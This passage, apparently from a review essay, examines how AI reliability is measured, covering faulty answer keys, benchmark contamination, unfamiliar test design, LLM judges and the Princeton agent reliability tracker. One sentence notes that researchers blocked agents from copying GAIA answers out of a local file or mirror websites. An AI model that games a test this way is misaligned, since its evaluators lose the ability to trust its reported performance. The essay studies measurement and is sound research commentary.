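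Excluding the faulty tasks, which were half of the total, raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the agents passed the faulty tasks five times out of five only 1.6% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues had looked for faults partly by searching for tasks with very low success rates, but they checked each one by hand.

However, faulty tasks don't explain the agents' inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 clean tasks. On the clean tasks, accuracy was higher and the agents' confidence matched their success better. A confident, correct agent looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. But consistency across runs and robustness to changed conditions, including paraphrased instructions, did not reliably improve.

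Older benchmarks have similar faults. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen of them by inspecting every question that at least one of several models got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. Faults in the benchmark had caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, both sets of school mathematics problems. The share was 5% on high-school mathematics from MMLU and 10% on Winograd WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to. This method can't find a wrong answer key that every model matched, so it may undercount the faults.

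Cleaning the benchmarks also made real failures easier to see. On questions of the form "What happened second: X or Y?", three of the models, all from January 2025 or earlier, named the first event over 85% of the time. Other models had no trouble with that form.

Such faults are still common in benchmarks that people use. *SALUS* (2026) reports errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. BIRD's maintainers had reviewed it in November 2025 but left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

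### An experiment that would separate the causes

Testers who run each wording once can't tell whether a different answer comes from the wording or from chance. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in any wording, while another always succeeds in half of the wordings and always fails in the rest. With one run per wording, both would be correct about half the time. Five runs per wording would show the difference, because the first model would get most wordings right in some runs and wrong in others, while the second would get the same result every time it saw a given wording.

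In their appendix, Romanou and colleagues extend their split of the variance to repeated runs. Let $p_{iw}$ be the model's chance of answering item $i$ correctly in wording $w$, and $p_i$ its average over wordings. The variance in correctness then has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{items}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_w(p_{iw})\big]}_{\text{wordings}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,w}\big[p_{iw}(1-p_{iw})\big]}_{\text{runs}}.$$

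For the model that always has a 50% chance, the wording part is 0 and the run part is 0.25. For the other model, the wording part is 0.25 and the run part is 0. Turning sampling off reduces the run part but doesn't guarantee that it will be zero, because rounding on a busy server can still change a reply.

A full experiment would test every combination of question, wording, run and scorer. With 200 questions in ten wordings and five runs of each, a model would produce 10,000 replies. A rigid program and several LLM judges would score every reply, and people would check a sample. If accuracy falls in one wording under the rigid program but not under the judges or the people, the fall is an artefact of scoring. If all the scorers find that the same answers change between right and wrong across wordings, and the changes persist over repeated runs, the model is sensitive to the wording. People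 would also have to check beforehand that the answer keys are right and that the rewordings keep each question's meaning.

Several judges are necessary because more questions can't correct for the preferences of one. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score the replies of 42 systems three times each. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance due to real differences between systems, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance that arises because different judges favour different systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the scores approaches

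$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

When judges scored replies one at a time on a scale on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, this limit was 0.60 for the full set of judges and 0.80 for the six newest. When the judges compared pairs of replies instead, the limit rose to 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. A judge that marks casual replies too strictly would cause a similar problem in a test of wording, and asking more questions would only measure its bias more precisely.

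The judges also have to score some replies twice with the same instructions, and the testers should report how often the two scores agree alongside the effect of rewording. For example, when Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on the coherence task, it agreed with itself on 99.8% of exact repeats and 79.2% of reworded instructions, a loss of 20.6 points. When they ran it through agent software, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%, a loss of 12.4 points. The judge looked less sensitive to wording in the second setup because it was already inconsistent on exact repeats.

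Repeated runs are useful only if the model produces a new reply each time. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated calls had at first returned a stored response, because the service reused earlier responses for identical requests. An airline that tested its chatbot through such a service would measure almost perfect consistency, even if the chatbot's newly generated replies would vary widely.

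## Whether a test can still be unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

An input is out of distribution only relative to a particular training distribution, which developers of commercial language models usually keep secret. Suppose an airline tests a chatbot on a public set of refund questions and it scores 95%. The model may be able to handle new refund questions, or its training data may have contained these ones. Leakage of test questions into training data is called contamination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns of a subtler version, in which a model looks robust because the benchmark merely resembles its pretraining data.

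### Photographs that are no longer strange enough

The problem is easiest to see in image recognition. ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test from 2019, adds blur, noise and other distortions to photographs. These distortions were new to models trained only on the clean photographs of ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, object that today's models train on web collections such as LAION, which contain many blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. They searched LAION for the names of the distortions and easily found examples. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has trained on similarly distorted pictures.

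Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that should be very rare online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The researchers tested 58 models and had 19 people sort the same kinds of picture into 16 categories such as bird, boat and chair.

The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. The best model was far ahead on the stickers, but people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The comparison favours the models, because people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds and the best model was picked from 58. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that web-trained models can handle only distortions that appeared in their training data.

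That conclusion depends on the distortions being new, and the evidence for this is indirect. Li and colleagues partly infer it from the models' low scores, but a test can be hard without being new. They also tuned the strongest distortions until either people or one particular model could only guess. Their better evidence is a standard measure of the distance between image collections, which is about 70 between LAION and the new test and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The greater distance doesn't prove that LAION contains nothing like the new images.

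Training one model on the distortions raised its accuracy from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics, which showed that the distorted pictures were still recognisable. If the pictures ended up in ordinary training data, the test would stop being unfamiliar.

### What "unfamiliar" could still mean

An individual test input can still be new to a model trained on the web. Chess has about $10^{43}$ legal positions, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have seen fewer than one in $10^{29}$ of them, even if every token held a different position. *Contextures* (2025) claims that a pretraining set is so large that it very likely contains any given test sample, so only changes in the mix of inputs still matter. That is false for individual inputs, though it is more plausible for kinds of input.

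*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can establish which categories are missing from the training data of models trained on the open web, because categories have no clear boundaries and outsiders can't inspect most of the data. It proposes calling an object in a picture out of distribution if training probably taught the model little about it, for instance because it sits in the background or has an unusual shape. It finds such objects using image models that score how well a picture matches a description. This makes the definition usable but partly circular, because if testers select objects that some models match poorly to their descriptions, it is unsurprising that other models do badly on them too.

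Unfamiliarity can also be a matter of degree. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compared each test picture with the most similar picture in the training data and found that accuracy correlated strongly with this similarity. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares language models' output with their pretraining data, but cautions that similarity scores don't directly measure novelty. Both methods need access to the training data.

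Testers without that access can try to build a test in a way that ensures it is new, as Li and colleagues did. This is difficult for language models mainly because the training data can contain the same question in different words.

### Copies that share no wording

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates that this search misses. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, however different the wording.

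One search for duplicated test problems covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything it was trained on. It found at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. About half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the data word for word, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed.

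The MBPP figure is less alarming than it seems. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that a large collection of Python code would very likely contain.

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in half and trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of the questions in one half. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by as much on the other half, but stayed at about 28% on a related benchmark. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved at the benchmark but not at the wider skill. However, guessing would score about 24% on the related benchmark, so it may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. Training on duplicates of the Python exercises also raised accuracy on a second programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

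A repeat of the MuSR experiment used a realistic number of duplicates, four per question among 10,000 training examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of the test that had not been duplicated than the same models did when trained without duplicates.

A secret test can still be familiar to a model. If its questions are new but were written by the same method as a public benchmark's, a model trained on copies of the public questions may do well on both.

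Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that this doesn't matter because developers can aim to put every common task into the training data. The airline might accept that for its most common requests, but the training data wouldn't include a fare launched last week.

### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They filled each template 50 times with new names and numbers, which gave 5,000 problems. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and the added detail is that five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Several models subtracted those five from the total.

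The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 25 models, all of which are now outdated.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning. The third column of scores is consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that the models had learned that nearly every number in a school problem matters. A pupil who had learned the same thing might subtract the kiwis too.

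The second column also has problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. For Phi-2, the fall disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, left them with no explanation except patterns learned in training.

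A fall that isn't statistically significant may still be real. With only 100 original problems, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so this test can easily miss a small effect. Most models' scores fell, but this is weaker evidence of a real effect than it seems. The models all faced the same 100 templates and the same larger numbers, so their results are not independent.

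### Whether the new questions are harder

Suppose a model scores $a_{\text{old}}$ on a public benchmark and $a_{\text{new}}$ on a new version of it. Let $a^*_{\text{old}}$ be the score it would have got on the public benchmark if it had never seen those questions or copies of them. Then

$$a_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(a_{\text{old}}-a^*_{\text{old}})}_{\text{help from exposure}}+\underbrace{(a^*_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{new}})}_{\text{extra difficulty}}.$$

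Testers observe only the total change in score between the old questions and the new ones. A fall of 8 points could come entirely from the model's exposure to the old questions or entirely from the new questions being harder. The two effects can also cancel out, so a model that has memorised the benchmark may show no fall if the new questions are easier.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. To keep the two sets close in difficulty, they matched them on the number of steps and the size of the answers, and then ran several checks.

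| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| People solve problems from each set for 15 minutes | 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones on average | The new set is no harder |
| People try to pick the one new problem out of five | Right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing | The two sets look alike |
| Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, take both sets | Almost no difference | The new set is no harder for models without exposure |
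| Compare each model's fall with the probability it gives to GSM8K's text | Models that found the text more probable tended to fall more ($r^2=0.36$) | Exposure explains part of the fall |

The third check is a good idea, but the two models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, are so weak that they probably solved too few problems for a difference to show.

The largest drops in accuracy were about 8%, and most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved over half of the new problems, so it had done more than memorize answers.

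Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the leading models did well because their developers had filtered the data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and Mistral probably would not have cleaned the data for only one model. It is more likely that stronger models learn the method even if they have also seen the answers.

However, GSM1k resembles GSM8K so closely that it can't detect shallow generalisation. A model trained on thousands of reworded GSM8K problems would improve on both sets. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing the model on a different benchmark from the same field, on which it already scores well above chance. If training raises the score on the original benchmark but not on the added one, the gain is probably shallow.

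### Questions dated after training

Another way to avoid exposure is to use only questions written after a model's training data was collected, such as this year's examination papers. The training data then can't contain those questions, unless they were reused from older ones, but it may contain earlier questions that need the same solution. Testers also have to replace the test whenever a model with newer data comes out.

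Newer questions may also be harder, but comparing models with different cutoff dates can reveal this. Suppose one model's training data ends in March and another's ends in September. If questions became harder in March, both models should do worse on questions published from then on. If the first model's accuracy falls on questions published after March and the second's on those published after September, exposure to the older questions during training is the better explanation.

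### Invented rules and random chessboards

Changing the rules can also make a test unfamiliar. *MatheMagic* (2025) gives models examples of arithmetic that follows altered rules and asks them to continue. Most of the problems can't be solved with ordinary arithmetic. Qwen2.5 32B began to adapt as it got more examples, but it still gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain, and weaker models gave it even more often.

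This test measures both how well a model learns a new rule and how well it sets aside an old one. An airline that cuts its cancellation window from 24 hours to 12 needs a chatbot that can do both. For a completely new type of fare, the chatbot only needs to learn the new rule.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of chess but made the positions more unusual. They asked models, run at their lowest reasoning settings, for the best move in 500 positions of each of three kinds, and counted how often the proposed move was illegal.

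| Kind of position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least 1,000 times in a database of master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Reached by ten random moves from each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random on the board | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence, because the rules about which moves are legal are the same in every position. But they may be harder to apply on a random board. For example, the player to move can start in check, which makes most moves illegal. Some of Claude's errors may also be notation errors, since 14.4% of its answers weren't valid chess notation and counted as illegal.

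GPT-5 chose much better chess moves when it reasoned more before answering. Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. More reasoning cut the average loss per move from about 850 centipawns to 299 on random boards, and from about 51 to 12 in common positions. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 800 centipawns to under 300, but the ratio between them rose from 16 to 25. The researchers conclude from the ratio that reasoning widened the gap.

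The paper acknowledges that the unfamiliar positions may just be harder, and it had no human players for comparison. The losses of Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program, also varied with the kind of position, from 4 to 54 centipawns per move. These losses are far smaller than any language model's on random boards, but their variation suggests that the three kinds of position aren't equally hard.

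*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranges the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one arrangement, the text winds back and forth like a snake. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically. The mathematics is identical in both, so the lower score comes from difficulty reading the text. A high score does not prove that a model can reason about new problems, because these problems date from 2024 and 2025, and a model that unscrambles a famous one may remember the answer.

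### Training a model on known data

Researchers who train a model themselves can know what it has seen. For *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain practically no typos. They then gave it stories in which a growing share of words had one typo each.

One study examined a model's internal activity instead of its accuracy. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into separate features, each standing roughly for one concept. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of words containing typos. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than on clean text.

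Suresh and colleagues also added typos to questions from MMLU. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, from 82% to 75% for GPT-4o mini and from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. More of Llama's features also became active as the typos increased. But Llama's huge training set almost certainly included typos, so the increase can't be due to typos being new to it. We can't tell from a rise in active features whether a model has seen that kind of input before.

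GPT-4o mini's accuracy also fell unevenly. It dropped 7 points when the share of typos reached 5%, and only 6 more when the share rose to 75%, so something other than the number of typos may have contributed to the first drop.

Changing the training data gives clearer evidence than changing the test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained the image model CLIP on web photographs after removing drawings and other artistic renditions. The resulting model did much worse on renditions than a CLIP model trained on an equally large sample that still included them. The test was the same for both models, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Part of CLIP's apparent robustness to drawings therefore came from having seen drawings in training. Kandpal and colleagues applied the same method to a language model, retraining it after deleting documents about certain facts.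 Retraining the largest commercial models from scratch costs too much to be a routine check.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't copy an answer that doesn't exist. "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts" (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three the next day over a sign error. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026).

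This is the strongest evidence that models can go beyond stored answers. The problem was unsolved, so the training data had no reworded solution for filters to miss. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models of 2024 repeat reasoning steps from their training data. That explanation could hold for this model only in a weak form, because even if the individual steps were familiar, the model had to combine them into a solution that mathematicians had not found.

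The release gives less information about how unfamiliar the problems were in other respects. Mathematicians often write a lot about a problem before anyone solves it, and the training data probably contained much of that work. In the chess experiment's terms, these problems may be more like positions reached by random moves than like pieces scattered over the board.

The figures also don't measure how often a model succeeds on an arbitrary new problem. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but the 372 include partial progress, and the rate depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. People have also already tried and failed to solve open problems, so a model that makes progress on only 9% of them might still solve nearly all new exam questions. To estimate a general success rate, testers would have to define a collection of new problems, draw from it at random and report the result of every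 attempt.

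## Whether more capable models become more robust in every sense

OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but an airline can't conclude from this that such a model would answer the same refund question correctly a thousand times in a row. On one view it would, because unreliability is only a lack of capability. A chatbot that gets a question wrong in one run out of ten hasn't quite mastered the task, and better training will fix this along with its other weaknesses. On another view, reliability is a separate property, and models will keep failing erratically until developers work on it directly. If so, waiting for the next model may not help the airline.

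The title of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Zhou and others, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, states an early version of the separate-property view. The models in the study are now outdated, and the research relevant to current models is from 2026.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The models worked as agents on the 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* that have sound answer keys, and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

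The researchers ran each task five times under normal conditions, then changed one thing at a time. For one test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions. In another, tools failed with a probability of 20%, for example by rejecting a login. In a third, the tools' interfaces changed, with renamed fields or dates in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of its actions for broken rules.

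Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while reliability (the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability) rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and slightly on GAIA, and its three component scores changed in different ways.

Outcome consistency stayed low, meaning that agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

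Most agents handled broken tools and altered interfaces well, but paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. One agent that solved 68.5% of GAIA tasks lost nearly a quarter of its successes when the instructions were paraphrased. Paraphrasing the multiple-choice questions in Brittlebench barely changed the average score for most models. Rabanser and colleagues explain that a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas an agent on the open web may respond to a new phrasing with a different search and build on its early mistakes. GAIA also accepts only exact answers, so a paraphrase that makes the required format less clear could cause an agent to lose the point even if its research was sound.

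Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, clearly improved. But on GAIA, newer agents were mostly no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong. An airline could trust such an agent's estimate that it succeeds 80% of the time and still not know which 20% of cases to send to staff.

Newer agents also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

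### Results for newer models

The final study includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* listed no newer models in late November 2026. All four models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The team also blocked several ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from a file in the agent's own folder and from websites that host copies of the benchmark. Copied answers would have inflated accuracy and probably consistency too.

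The tracker's main table doesn't name the agents, but the separate results for GPT-5.5 identify its row. Scores are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness to paraphrase | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Median accuracy | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
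| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Whether the gains in reliability are small depends partly on the scale. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, so the others have little room to do better. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still improves more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is less dramatic than it looks when the two are plotted as lines with very different slopes.

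Across all 15 agents, overall reliability correlates with accuracy at 0.92. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores. Both results give more support than the study's headline does to the view that more capable models are more robust.

### Evidence that stronger models are steadier

In the paraphrase experiments by Faghih and colleagues, larger models were generally more stable. On TruthfulQA, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) received different verdicts for different wordings of the same question 41% of the time, compared with 26% for the largest (32 billion). The Qwen3 models were also more stable on average when they wrote out long reasoning before answering. The gap between any-wording and all-wordings accuracy was widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower for the strongest, but it never disappeared.

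Humanity's First Exam provides the most striking support for the view that more capable models are more robust. All 12 of the models that Kelly and colleagues compared directly, including both leading and cheaper ones, could solve nearly every family of questions at least once, but their scores for succeeding every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The best and worst of these models therefore differ greatly in how consistently they do things that all of them can do.

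Two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, still scored almost 19 points apart, so general capability doesn't determine the score alone. However, the filter that chose the questions may have favoured OpenAI's models.

### How much of this is arithmetic

Higher accuracy guarantees some improvement in reliability, because an accuracy of $a$ limits pass^k to between $a^k$ and $a$. The table shows these limits for eight attempts.

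| Accuracy | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Two models with 60% accuracy can differ greatly in how often they succeed on every attempt at a task, but this difference nearly disappears at 99.9% accuracy. If pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) rises from 43% to 92%, the whole increase could therefore come from accuracy rising from 90% to 99%, with errors spread across tasks as evenly as before.

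The same reasoning applies to rewording. If a model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong, there are few questions on which rewording can change whether its answer is correct. The share of questions it gets right under at least one wording must therefore be close to the share it gets right under every wording. Faghih and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

Testing whether reliability is a separate property requires comparing models of similar accuracy. On TruthfulQA, six of the 13 models answered more than half of the original questions correctly. Among these six, the more accurate a model was, the less often its verdict changed with the wording, from 31% of questions for GPT-3.5 to 21% for GPT-4.1. Differences in accuracy therefore left little of the variation in stability unexplained. On SimpleQA, however, two models with similar accuracy differed widely in stability.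 GPT-4.1-mini got 16% of its questions right and GPT-4o got 20%, but the verdict changed on 18% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 34% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o declined to answer about half the time, and some of these changes were between declining and giving a wrong answer. A tendency to decline can thus affect stability without much effect on accuracy.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee the other kinds of robustness, because unrequested cancellations and errors about bereavement fares can be too rare to lower accuracy much.

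### Whether the Princeton measures hold accuracy fixed

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise measured reliability, but the measures only partly achieve this.

Predictability is the clearest problem. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and its result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a squared difference of 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Overconfident agents therefore score higher on predictability whenever they solve more tasks, even if their confidence remains uninformative. Across the tracker's 15 agents, predictability and accuracy correlate at 0.93.

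Safety overlaps with accuracy for a simpler reason. An agent that refunds the wrong amount fails the task and also breaks a rule.

Robustness to paraphrase is measured as the share of its accuracy an agent keeps, so losing the same number of percentage points lowers the score more for an agent that started low. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent kept 88% of its accuracy under paraphrase and the least accurate kept 66%. The first started at 79.2% and lost about 9.5 points, while the second started at 12.9% and lost about 4.4. Which agent is more robust depends on whether a user cares about the share of successes lost or the number of extra failures.

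To measure outcome consistency, the researchers originally tried to divide the variance in an agent's results on each task by the largest variance possible at that success rate. This can't work for a single pass-or-fail task, because the success rate determines the variance. Because of an error in the estimate, every task with mixed results scored zero, even one on which the agent succeeded four times out of five. The corrected formula divides by a constant instead, so it gives that task a score of 0.36 but no longer adjusts for accuracy.

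The adjustment does work across a whole benchmark, where it amounts to calculating brittleness with repeated runs in place of rewordings. Let $p_t$ be the agent's chance of success on task $t$ and $a$ its average over tasks. Then

$$\text{run share}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_t\big[p_t(1-p_t)\big]}{a(1-a)}$$

is 100% if the agent has the same chance of success on every task and 0 if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, whatever its accuracy. The table applies this formula to four agents on GAIA, with a correction for the small number of runs.

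| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 30% |
| Highest overall reliability | 68.5% | 0.84 | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 54% |
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.84 | 45% |

The most and least accurate agents have the same outcome consistency, but the least accurate one is consistent mainly because it keeps failing. After adjusting for accuracy, its results are more erratic than those of the most accurate agent.

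GPT-5.5 and the agent with 68.5% accuracy differ by about 6 points in accuracy, but GPT-5.5 has about a 50% chance of succeeding in both of two runs, compared with about 64% for the other agent. This pair is the best evidence that something other than accuracy matters. Across all 15 agents, run share correlates with accuracy at about −0.5. More accurate agents therefore tend to be less erratic than accuracy alone would require, though with so few agents the true correlation could be close to zero.

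The experiment's temperature settings make newer models look worse. The researchers set the temperature to zero for other models, but reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran with their providers' defaults. Some of the reasoning models' inconsistency may therefore come from random sampling.

### Systematic and random errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail consistently or erratically as they grow. They were concerned that a very capable model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would pose a different danger from one that made unpredictable blunders.

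They sampled at least 30 replies to most questions and split the error into bias, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. For a task with success rate $p$, the squared-error version of the split is

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. A model that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an error-incoherence of 0, because every failure repeats. A model with a 90% chance of success on each task has an error-incoherence of 0.9. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options, but the researchers found the same pattern with every version they tried.

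One study compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on MMLU and grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence rose because systematic errors fell faster than random ones as models grew. Performance improved with size in every group, and fastest on the hardest questions. The rise is also expected arithmetically. If a model has the same chance of success on every question, its error-incoherence under squared error equals its accuracy, so improving from 20% to 50% accuracy on hard questions raises its error-incoherence from 0.2 to 0.5.

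The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions is more informative, because accuracy was rising there too, which by the same arithmetic would push error-incoherence up. The fall suggests that a growing share of the remaining mistakes were ones the model made every time. Wrong answer keys could contribute, since they also cause repeated failures.

Hägele and colleagues also made a comparison that comes closer to holding accuracy fixed, splitting each model's runs on a GPQA question by whether its reasoning was longer or shorter than its median. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were substantially more random in the longer runs. Coding agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions. Longer reasoning may not cause the randomness, since a model may write more when it is unsure. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of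 them.

Random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of attempts and the bias didn't change. An airline could use this method to answer questions about refund rules, but not to cancel bookings. Hägele and colleagues also note that averaging over repeated attempts doesn't work for actions that can't be undone.

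The commercial models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, date from 2025, and the largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about the size of random errors in today's best models.

### The objection that capability makes reliability redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. They compare this to fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group than another. But they call the argument "practically vacuous" because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Until accuracy is perfect, two equally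 accurate agents can fail in different ways, with one failing on the same tasks each time and the other failing unpredictably.

This is a good argument for measuring reliability separately, but a weaker one that developers must work on it separately, because higher accuracy might still bring most of the improvement. The point about harder benchmarks also matters less to someone who needs a model for a fixed task. An airline's chatbot could become nearly perfect at refunds while agents still struggled with GAIA's successors, because new benchmarks don't make the refund rules harder.

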